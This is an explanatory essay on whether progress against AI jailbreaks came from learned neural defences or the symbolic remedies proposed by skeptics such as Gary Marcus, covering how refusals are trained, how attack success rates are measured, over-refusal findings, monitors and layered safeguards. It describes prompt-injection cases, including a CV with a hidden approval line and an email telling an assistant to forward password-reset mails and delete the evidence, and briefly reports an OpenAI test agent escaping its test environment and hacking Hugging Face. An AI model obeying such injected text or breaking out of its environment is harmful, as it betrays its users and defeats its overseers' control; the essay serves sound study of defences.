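# Whether progress against AI jailbreaks came from neural methods or from the skeptics' remedies

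## Jailbreaks, how defences are scored, and what neural and symbolic mean

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The term usually applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts automatically. Critics predicted that neural networks would stay easy to manipulate, and many recommended symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules and logic, either alone or combined with a neural network. Since 2023 the best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak, though none is secure, and most of the improvement has come from neural components. How far this record counts against the critics depends partly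 on definitions and on how researchers measure a defence.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first phase of its training, from an enormous body of text that includes some dangerous knowledge. Developers then add refusals in two further steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts together with the answers they want, and adjust the parameters so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt x whose desired answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

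−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

averaged over all the examples, where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. Harm appears nowhere in this formula. It enters through the data, because some of the prompts are harmful requests and the desired answer to each of them is a refusal. A small share of such examples goes a long way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusals, cites earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts.

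The second step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two versions that OpenAI has used. In the older one, the grade on a safety-related prompt depended on whether the model had correctly refused, which made its behaviour depend heavily on how a request looked. When they gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material common in fireworks, it fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the more suspiciously worded one. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the grade to r = h × s, where h scores the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that seriously breaks the safety policy has s = 0, so its grade is 0 however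 helpful it is.

Either way, the model learns a tendency, and it errs in both directions. A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which a model may refuse because it shares the word "shoot" with "How do I shoot someone?" They fine-tuned small open models on safety examples and then tested them on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The usual training answer gives a stock apology and then a reason. After training on such answers, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless questions in one test set and 41% in another. When Kim and Kim cut the apology and kept the reason, the figures rose to 71% and 60%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A defence can therefore look strong against attacks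 simply because it refuses many requests, so an attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, which a system's main user carries out through queries to the model. The model is following its user, and the problem is what the user wants.

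In prompt injection, an outsider places text in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser or a mail program) obeys it as if it were the user's instruction. The user is often the victim. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. NIST calls this kind of attack by an outsider *indirect* prompt injection and uses "direct" for users who override the instructions of an application's designer.

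Jailbreaks and indirect injections can overlap, since an outsider's hidden text may use the same techniques as a jailbreak, but they pose different problems for a defender. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes them by authorisation: in a jailbreak the user is entitled to give instructions but asks for something that is never permitted, while in an indirect injection the source of the instruction has no such entitlement. Ben Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* (2026), separates "authority attacks" from "capability elicitation" on similar grounds. A program can often check where a piece of text came from, but it is much harder to write a check for whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon, because that depends on what the answer means.

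### How researchers score a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help under a stated test. What counts as one attempt varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the published rates are really fractions of goals. A goal is a harmful request, for example one for help with a phishing website, and many studies count it as met if any one of K tries succeeds:

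attack success rate = goals met within K tries ÷ all goals tested

A larger K raises the success rate even when the attack and the model stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2023 study that compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% for one and 31% for the other. The first attack had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. Even an attack that works on a request only once in a hundred tries would have about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392.

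Results also depend on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack, which relied on translation, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

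Using the same judge throughout does not make a comparison fair. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Both can differ from one model to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems with the same true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still come out at 60% and 46%.

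A success rate also does not measure how serious each successful jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak works only on requests that were probably harmless or ambiguous anyway, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies set different thresholds for "most". It is the worst case for a defender because an attacker only has to discover it once and can then keep reusing it.

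Static attacks are fixed in advance, such as a published list of prompts that researchers run against each new model. In an adaptive attack, a person or program looks at which attempts failed and revises them to get past the defence. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a low attack success rate on them is weak evidence that a model will withstand an adaptive attacker. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find, and that the results describe a model only at the time of testing.

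### From one attempt to a campaign

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 200, this comes to about 87%, so a defence that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would probably fail at least once against someone who tries 200 times.

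| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |

Goertzel, who argues that any serious security claim has to concern whole campaigns, approximates a campaign's chance of success as n × p. This works only while the product is small. For 200 attempts at 1%, it gives a probability of 2, which is impossible. The table also shows that if a better defence cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a real burden on the attacker, but the chance never reaches zero.

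Nguyen and colleagues observed this effect when they put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording, with no jailbreak. Their stricter judge found no successes with one try per request, but with 100 tries it found at least one success for half of the requests, although some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic.

The 87% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent. For example, targets differ in difficulty. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had been declining, yet Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* put the rate at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, p would be nearly 7%, and at least one of a hundred attempts would almost always succeed. But the rate would also be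 50% if half of the targets gave way every time and the other half never did, and then further attempts would gain nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues saw how much this spread matters when they varied how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. Average success on a single try stayed near 20% across most settings, but the more random settings gave many requests a small chance of success where they had practically none before, and success over 49 tries went up.

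Attackers and defenders also react to each other. An attacker who learns from failures raises p during a campaign, but a defender may notice those failures. David C recommends logging enough to catch attackers while they are still refining an attack, and NIST lists bans and query limits among the possible responses. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and within weeks Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it caused more false refusals.

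### Neural, symbolic and hybrid methods

Almost every working defence combines learned parts with ordinary code, so it is most useful to classify defences by which part makes the decisive judgement. In a neural method, parameters learned from data make it. The standard example is a trained harm classifier. Developers show a model many texts labelled "harmful" or "harmless", and training adjusts its parameters until its scores match the labels. Given a new request, the classifier might produce a score of 0.93, and the system blocks anything above 0.5. The comparison with 0.5 is a trivial hand-written rule, while the learned parameters handle the difficult part, which is producing the score. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are of this general type. The company deliberately sets them to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

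In a symbolic method, explicit rules, logic or program code determine the decisive judgement. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. For example, a programmer could block a mail assistant from using the payments tool while it handles a message from outside the company. The code checks only the sender, so clever wording in the message makes no difference. Rules about content are much easier to evade. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

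A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, method depends on both learned components and explicit rules, though how much of each it needs to qualify is disputed. For example, a short logic program might block a request if it concerns a dangerous pathogen, asks for laboratory steps, and comes from someone who is not a verified researcher. The program can check the last condition in a database, but a classifier has to read the request to determine the first two. The program then draws the conclusion and can list the conditions that led to it. Translating ordinary text into formal statements in this way is called grounding. Grounding errors carry through to the decision, so if the classifier misses the pathogen, the program will wrongly allow the request even though its reasoning is valid.

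Goertzel proposes a larger system on the same principle, which he sums up as "Neural generates; symbolic judges." A language model writes an answer, and the system holds it back if it looks risky. Other models and analysis programs translate the answer into a formal description of what it would enable, and a probabilistic logic system decides whether this user may see the answer. Any one analyser can flag a problem, but none can clear an answer just by finding nothing wrong.

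### The situation in 2023

In 2023 refusal training was the main protection on language models, and both hand-written and automated attacks broke it easily. Yuan and colleagues recount that OpenAI's policy when it launched GPT-4 that year was effectively binary, in that the model was to refuse any prompt that sought advice for wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. *Jailbroken* (2023) traced the failures of such training to two causes. Developers had trained the same model both to be capable and helpful and to refuse, and an attacker could set one objective against the other. Pretraining had also covered a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model could understand kinds of request it had never learned to refuse. Some attacks found by automated search on models with openly available parameters also worked on closed commercial ones. Repeating a request could be enough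 to break Llama 2, which Meta released that year. In a later test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the 7B version 50 times each, unaltered, at a setting that made its output highly random. Their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. Some of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using dating apps, so the figure overstates the danger, but the model had ranked among the safest in the study that compiled the list.

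## The skeptics' case: what they predicted and what they proposed

Years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot, critics of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, described how easily unusual inputs could mislead these networks. The most persistent critic has been Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has written about flaws in neural networks since 1992. The skeptics argue that networks learn surface correlations in their training data, so inputs unlike that data mislead them. They predict that more data and larger models will not make networks reliable, and they propose adding symbols, rules or explicit reasoning. The claims are separate, so someone could agree that networks learn correlations and still expect engineers to build a neural defence that works well enough.

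### The diagnosis: correlations without understanding

Marcus built the diagnosis on a small experiment from 1997. He trained simple networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, whose output is the same as its input. The inputs were binary numbers, and all the training examples were even, so their last digit was always 0. The networks learned the examples and also got some new even numbers right. But when Marcus gave them 15, which is 1111 in binary, they returned 14, or 1110. They kept putting a 0 in the last position, as in every training example. Adding layers did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks can interpolate within a "training space" around their examples but cannot extrapolate beyond it.

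Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns about the technique and treated the ease of fooling it as an extension of this problem. He acknowledged that the networks of 1997 were much simpler than those of 2018, so he relied on newer work for evidence that the problem had survived. Image systems had mistaken a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator, and lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. One passage mentioned that the quarterback John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and a model correctly named Elway when asked who had been 38 in that game. Jia and Liang then added an invented sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered "Jeff Dean". Across the sixteen models, such sentences cut average accuracy from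 75% to 36%.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, used the same example and called such competence "pointillistic", meaning that a system handles many cases but fails unpredictably on others that look similar. He had given a similar explanation in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* (January 2018) for why a printed patch made a Google image system mistake a banana for a toaster, saying that the machine "doesn't understand the scene as a whole". He has kept to this diagnosis, and in Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* (2025) he described failure outside the training distribution as the common thread in his writings of 1998, 2001, 2018 and 2022.

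The diagnosis applies to jailbreaks because a model has to follow a kind of instruction when it refuses a request. In an early 2025 interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus compared the meaning of "even number" with a list of all the even numbers. He said networks work at the level of the list, so nobody can tell them "don't lie" and expect them to comply reliably. On this view, a model that has learned to refuse has learned from many examples of harmful requests without acquiring the concept of harm. He made a similar point about ChatGPT in February 2023, when he called its guardrails "driven more by text similarity than any true moral calculus".

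Some evidence on refusals fits this description well, such as o3's sensitivity to wording and the false refusals that the word "shoot" can trigger. *Jailbroken* partly supports the diagnosis. The first cause it identifies, the narrow range of safety training, is close to what Marcus had been saying about training spaces. The second, the conflict between helping and refusing, could affect even a model that understood every request perfectly.

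In December, Marcus (2025) added stranger examples in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*. If a user tells a language model that somebody likes yellow, the model becomes more likely than chance to guess that this person drives a school bus. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans and colleagues prompted one model to love owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model acquired a preference for owls, although the sequences contained no references to owls. When the researchers fine-tuned another model on outdated bird names, it began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. These results are good evidence that models pick up correlations nobody intended. They bear less directly on jailbreaks, because in the owl and bird experiments the researchers altered the models' parameters, which a chatbot user cannot do.

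### The forecast: no number of patches will be enough

In 2018 Marcus was cautious about predicting the future. Almost every item on his list of concerns contains the words "thus far", and he wrote of the previous four years' work on fooling that "despite much active research, no robust solution has been found". He also allowed that developers could widen the training space by adding altered examples, though he thought this more useful for images than for language. In the 2020 paper he predicted more firmly that systems that do not reason over detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", an early OpenAI language model that wrote fluently but lost track of simple facts. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he denied that larger models' improvement at predicting words measured comprehension. He cited a Google paper which, by his account, found bigger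 models more fluent but no more trustworthy.

Marcus's statements about jailbreaks became more absolute over time. His February 2023 essay had described ChatGPT as a foretaste of "an ethical guardrail that will take years to perfect", which left open the possibility that someone would perfect it. In April 2024 Anthropic reported many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The same day, in *An unending array of jailbreaking*, Marcus wrote that developers patch some attacks but that there would very likely always be more. He argued that nobody can give strong guarantees about language models because nobody knows exactly how they work. He added that security depends on leaving attackers few ways in, and that language models appear to have infinitely many. That July, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why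 the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) predicted that language models were "simply never going to work reliably", at least in the general form people had hoped for.

In June 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *LLMs* that people could still use "a bit of jailbreaking" to coax Anthropic's model Claude into helping them build biological weapons, although its instructions prohibited this. Models had failed to keep to their instructions from the start, he wrote, and "it is not getting better". Two months later, he and Nathan Hamiel, a research director at the firm Kudelski Security, wrote *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (Marcus and Hamiel, 2025), about agents that write and run software for a user. They warned that a thousand patches would not be enough against prompt injection, because the same attack had too many variations.

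These statements contain different predictions. The claim that there will always be another jailbreak could be true even if jailbreaks became a hundred times harder to find. "It is not getting better" is a claim about a trend, and measurements of how long attackers need could refute it. Marcus gave no success rate, level of effort or date for either claim, so the first is very hard to refute and readers must decide what would count against the second.

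Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, made a comparable forecast about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. After ChatGPT falsely accused a US law professor of sexual harassment, OpenAI seems to have stopped it from answering any questions about that professor. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) argued that such case-by-case repairs cannot solve the problem. In an article for a general audience that June, he added that gradual improvement would not fix the models' tendencies to misinform and to reproduce bias.

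### The remedy, and the problems it was meant to solve

The argument for symbols starts from the identity experiment. A one-line program that returns x for any x would have handled 15 correctly without having processed an odd number before. In 2020 Marcus attributed this to variables. A programmer defines an operation for a whole class, such as all whole numbers, and it works on every member regardless of past experience. He admitted that this machinery explains nothing about learning, and in 2018 he had conceded that symbolic systems by themselves had often been brittle. He therefore proposed hybrids, with deep learning for perception and symbols for inference. The full 2020 design also called for a large store of knowledge, methods for reasoning with it, and internal models that track people, objects and events. By 2022 he was also arguing for symbols on safety grounds, because they lend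 themselves to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets its specification.

D’Avila Garcez favours a remedy applied during training, called the "neurosymbolic cycle". Developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, and put the consolidated knowledge back into the network before training continues. They can also impose requirements, for example that a decision must not depend on a person's race or gender. The main attraction is accountability, since an auditor can read an explicit rule and ask what would happen if it changed. In one case study, researchers extracted rules from a network that predicted problem gambling and used them to check the network for indirect gender bias. According to the June article, neurosymbolic methods should produce an AI that "will never hallucinate".

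Belle and Marcus (2026) are more guarded in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, although they regard neurosymbolic AI as perhaps the only promising approach. They warn that it is no "magic bullet" for trustworthiness. A network trained with logical constraints may not obey them, and it may learn properties other than the intended ones. This is a serious problem for the neurosymbolic cycle as a security measure, because once a rule is back inside the network, its enforcement depends on learned parameters again, and an attacker can look for inputs that make the network break it.

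None of this yet amounts to a proposal against jailbreaks. The skeptics had various failures in view when they recommended a cure:

| Date | Who | Problem in view | Proposed cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Marcus, in Scientific American | Doctored images that fool a classifier | "a different kind of AI architecture that's about explanation" |
| January 2018 | Marcus | Ten limits of deep learning, including the ease of fooling it | "integrate deep learning, which excels at perceptual classification, with symbolic systems" |
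| February 2020 | Marcus | Unreliable generalisation, with an adversarial example | "we must have the machinery of symbol-manipulation in our toolkit" |
| March 2022 | Marcus, in Nautilus | Errors on unusual inputs, weak reasoning, opacity | "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone (nor symbols alone)" |
| July 2024 | Marcus | Hallucinations and reasoning errors | "hybrid approaches, sometimes called neurosymbolic AI" |
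| May 2025 | d’Avila Garcez | Unreliability, unfairness, lack of accountability | "a new approach based on neurosymbolic AI" |
| June 2025 | Marcus | Models that disobey instructions, including through jailbreaks | "different architectures that can actually obey our instructions" |
| August 2025 | Marcus and Hamiel | Prompt injection in coding agents | "Refrain Restrict Trap" |
| 2026 | Belle and Marcus | Failures of reasoning and planning | "symbolic guardrails" |
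| June 2026 | Goertzel | Jailbreaks | "a more precise, rigorous logic process" as the judge |

Only Goertzel proposes symbolic reasoning specifically as a defence against jailbreaks. Marcus came closest in January 2018, when he answered a question about adversarial images by calling for a new architecture, but he did not say there that it should be symbolic. He also did not mention symbols in June 2025, when he included jailbreaks among his examples. *AI beyond ChatGPT* mentions jailbreaks only when it quotes an OpenAI board member's criticism of the company.

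Still, the 2018 paper implies that a hybrid of networks and symbols should be harder to fool, if networks are easy to fool because they extrapolate badly and operations over variables extrapolate well. However, Marcus never described how a symbolic component would recognise a harmful request in ordinary language. A rule that returns x for any x is easy to specify, but nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

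Marcus and Hamiel gave conventional security advice. They urged developers to refrain from using language models where the stakes are high, restrict what the models can read and execute, and trap suspicious inputs and outputs. Restricting permissions is a symbolic defence in the broad sense, because ordinary program code enforces the limit, though neither of them presents it as neurosymbolic AI. They doubted that even these measures would be enough against motivated attackers, and compared their advice to telling residents of a fancy Paris neighbourhood to lock their doors.

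### Goertzel's design: generate, then verify

Ben Goertzel, who develops an AI system called Hyperon, published his proposal in June 2026, after the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. According to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. That is an awkward case for any defence, since the person who wants to repair a flaw and the person who wants to exploit it can send the same request. Goertzel uses a similar request as an example, and his system would handle it as follows:

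1. A language model writes the fix. If the output looks risky, the system holds it in quarantine and does not yet show it to the user.
2. Several analysers turn the output into a formal description of what the code does, what resources it uses and what they could not work out. Some of them are language models that translate text into logic. Others are programs that trace the flow of data through the code, run it in an isolated environment or scan it for hidden content.
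3. Any analyser can raise an alarm, and the system treats whatever nobody could analyse as a risk.
4. Since the judge will see only the formal description, the system tests whether the description is faithful, for instance by reconstructing the output from it.
5. A probabilistic logic combines the description with policy rules, the user's previous requests and evidence about who is asking.
6. The system decides what to release. It might hand over the fix and a test for it while withholding the steps of a working attack, or first ask the user to prove ownership of the code. If it changes the output, it checks the new version again.

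The fifth step uses Probabilistic Logic Networks, a logic that is part of Hyperon. In its simplest form, it gives each statement two numbers, a strength and a confidence. Suppose the statement "this code is safe" has a strength of 0.95. Its confidence might be 0.9 if several analysers have run the code, but 0.1 if hardly anyone has checked it. With both numbers, the system can refuse when an output seems safe only for lack of evidence, which it couldn't detect from a single probability of 0.95. A person can also inspect the inferences the system made. Evidence about the user, such as a verified identity, has to come from outside the prompt, because the attacker writes the prompt.

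Suppose five analysers each miss 20% of dangerous outputs, and any one of them can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, all five miss the same dangerous output with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if each also raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless outputs, at least one will do so with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. If all five miss the same 20% of dangerous outputs, they catch no more of them than one analyser would. Goertzel's argument for open development centres on this point. He argues that verifiers trained by one company tend to fail together, whereas those from independent teams with different specialities would make different mistakes.

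Goertzel argues that using another language model to judge the output brings back the original problem, since an attacker who can game one model can try to game the next. He grants that a neural network could in principle do the necessary reasoning, but says today's models do not produce a calibrated and inspectable account of what an output does and who wants it. Their judgement is spread over a huge number of parameters, which in his view makes it easier to hack.

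The weak point is grounding, which still depends partly on language models. Instead of persuading the judge, an attacker can try to get those models to misdescribe the output. Running the code in isolation works well as a check for software, because it provides evidence that clever wording cannot change. Laboratory instructions in plain prose cannot be run this way, so their assessment depends much more on the translation. Goertzel concedes that there is no guarantee of capturing an output's true intent. He also considers biology a harder case than software because nobody can patch a released pathogen and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

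Goertzel writes that these mechanisms "work right now", but his post describes an architecture and reports no test results. It gives no attack success rate, false refusal rate or measure of the computation required, although he says the logic requires a lot. He has a stake in the answer because he developed the logic he would use, but he says that other neurosymbolic systems could take its place and proposes benchmarks to compare them.

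### How the skeptics read the present

The skeptics think the record since 2023 confirms their predictions. In October 2024, Marcus called the latest attacks "predictable" in *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese* and said that after years of jailbreaks the industry still had "nothing like a robust response". Around January 2025, he pointed out in *LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones* that even Microsoft now accepted that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". By December 2025, he had extended his complaint from security to alignment in general, saying of LLMs in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* that "you can't really align them".

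They can also cite evidence from people who test the defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that every leading system remained vulnerable and that a model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance. This supports the forecast that scale alone would not solve the problem. But Davies also found that some models had become much harder to break within six months, and credited developers' engineering work on safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's June 2025 statement that things were not getting better.

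A skeptic can answer that defenders will never finish patching. On this view, the safeguard that Anthropic trained after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's defences covered a kind of input that somebody had already discovered, and gave no assurance about the next one. In December 2025 Marcus had written that nobody would ever be able to patch "what is likely to be an endless list of vulnerabilities". If networks are dependable only near their training examples, defenders will have to keep adding examples for as long as attackers keep finding new inputs.

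## Two replies: learned defences did the work, and different attacks need different remedies

Defenders may be making progress even if the patching never ends. One reply to the skeptics is that defenders have made a lot of progress with neural methods. Another is that jailbreaks and prompt injection need different tools, so a remedy that is unnecessary for one may be right for the other.

### The argument from learned defences

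The first reply has five premises:

1. Since 2023 the best-defended models have become much harder to jailbreak. (Empirical.)
2. Learned components, such as refusal training and trained monitors, produced most of that improvement. (Empirical, and a claim about causes.)
3. Nothing like the skeptics' remedy, for example a logic engine that reasons over formal descriptions, did essential work in these defences. (Empirical.)
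4. A defence is neural if parameters learned from data make its decisive judgement. (A definition.)
5. If an improvement came about without a remedy, the remedy was not necessary for that improvement. (Logic.)

So the gains came from neural methods and did not require the skeptics' remedy. A hybrid might still have done better, and further gains might require one.

Much of the evidence for the first two premises comes from people who break models professionally. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, calls the safeguards of the best models imperfect but "much more robust" than those of earlier models. It attributes the improvement to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent that July. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive,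 described the layers in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Developers train the model to refuse, run separate models that screen its input, reasoning and output, and fit activation probes, which are small classifiers that read its internal states. All of these layers are learned. The third premise is harder to check, because developers publish their general methods but, as Gleave notes, keep most of the details private.

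### Why Gleave changed his mind

Gleave has worked for a decade on adversarial robustness, the resistance of AI systems to deliberately misleading inputs. According to *Adam Gleave*, a short profile by AI Frontiers, his research exposed weaknesses to such inputs even in Go programs that play better than any human, and FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (October 2024), Gleave called jailbreaks "still far from a solved problem". He now thinks the defender has the advantage, provided the developer uses the right technology and the attacker wants detailed help over many turns.

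His main reason is that jailbreaks differ from the older attacks on image classifiers. An attacker on a classifier looks for a change δ to an image x, too small for a person to see, that makes the label f(x + δ) differ from f(x), and one changed label is enough. A jailbroken model has to understand a harmful request and keep helping with it for thousands of tokens, and the attack fails if any monitor detects it.

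A simple calculation shows why length could help the defender. If a monitor checks a harmful answer at m points and has a chance d of noticing something at each, and the checks are independent, the answer gets through with probability

(1 − d)^m

With d = 2% and m = 200, this is about 1.8%. Someone who made 200 independent attempts would probably still get an answer through, but would not have a method that works on most requests. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which also accumulate over a long harmless answer. It also assumes independence, but Gleave says that layers of defence tend to fail together. For example, probes read the same internal states that produce the answer, so an attack that distorts those states can defeat both the probe and the model. Gleave was also surprised that appeals to authority and similar tricks work on the separate monitors as well as on the main model.

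Gleave's team has found a model's reasoning particularly hard to suppress. Attackers can disguise a request or an answer with a simple cipher, but the model usually still reasons in plain text before it answers. Even after a successful jailbreak, Gleave said, it is "really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do. If he could have only one layer of defence, he would choose a monitor that reads this reasoning and the output. As a second layer, he would train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which would also give the monitor more to read.

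*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same contrast. Researchers could say exactly what counted as a successful attack on an image classifier, but language models produce free-form text of any length, which makes it harder even to define "safe". The two arguments are compatible, because a long answer can give a monitor more to notice while leaving people unsure where harmful help begins. Gleave's account of biology supports this. He thinks harmful biological requests are easier to refuse partly because experts have sorted biological knowledge into fairly clear tiers, from school material to things no model should explain. In chemistry, by contrast, the names of the weapons are public and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry.

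Gleave makes an exception for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The request that got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 was dual-use. According to the security researcher Kate Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, the testers used code with known or planted vulnerabilities. Refusing such requests can block legitimate work. Gleave said that after an OpenAI test agent broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the closed models refused to help.

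More computation may resolve some of these cases, but others remain ambiguous however carefully a model reads them. Gleave would therefore like developers to track each account's reputation and ask for a minimum deposit, so that a banned attacker loses money. Goertzel's logic program would need the same kind of evidence about the user.

### From the defences to the skeptics

FAR.AI also argues that weaker developers could catch up by using existing methods. After testing four leading models, two of which withstood every attack, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "None of this requires a scientific breakthrough." Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal states, filtering its inputs and outputs, and training it to put the developer's instructions above the user's, all of which other companies already do in production. But FAR.AI's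 claim covers only a minimum standard based on static attacks, and Gleave estimates that safeguards take about a year to become reasonably robust.

Neither Gleave nor FAR.AI makes an argument about symbolic AI. In the interview, Gleave mentions formal verification only as a way to make the world's software harder to attack. Neither source draws the inference against the skeptics, and whether it holds depends on what the skeptics claimed. The record counts heavily against them if they meant that neural methods could never make jailbreaks much harder. But if they meant that attackers would always find another jailbreak, Gleave agrees, since he says that enough effort still produces a universal jailbreak in every model.

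Gleave also accepts part of the skeptics' diagnosis. He thinks many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts, works partly because safety training has mostly used short conversations. Training methods, he said, "work really great when you can stay on distribution", meaning close to the training examples. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^n possible prompts of length n, so developers can cover only a tiny share of the long ones. Marcus describes much the same limit with his idea of training spaces. Gleave's optimism depends on having other defences around the model to catch what it misses.

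### Splitting the question

Several security researchers treat an agent's permissions as a separate problem from what a model writes. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison distinguished moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, from security, which stops an attack from making the model leak private data or misuse a tool. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, granted that an AI filter might catch 99% of injected instructions, but said that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade".

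His example is an imaginary email assistant called Marvin. An attacker sends the user an email telling Marvin to search the mailbox for "password reset", forward the results and delete the evidence. Even if a filter missed the attack, a rule that Marvin may email only approved addresses would stop the forwarding.

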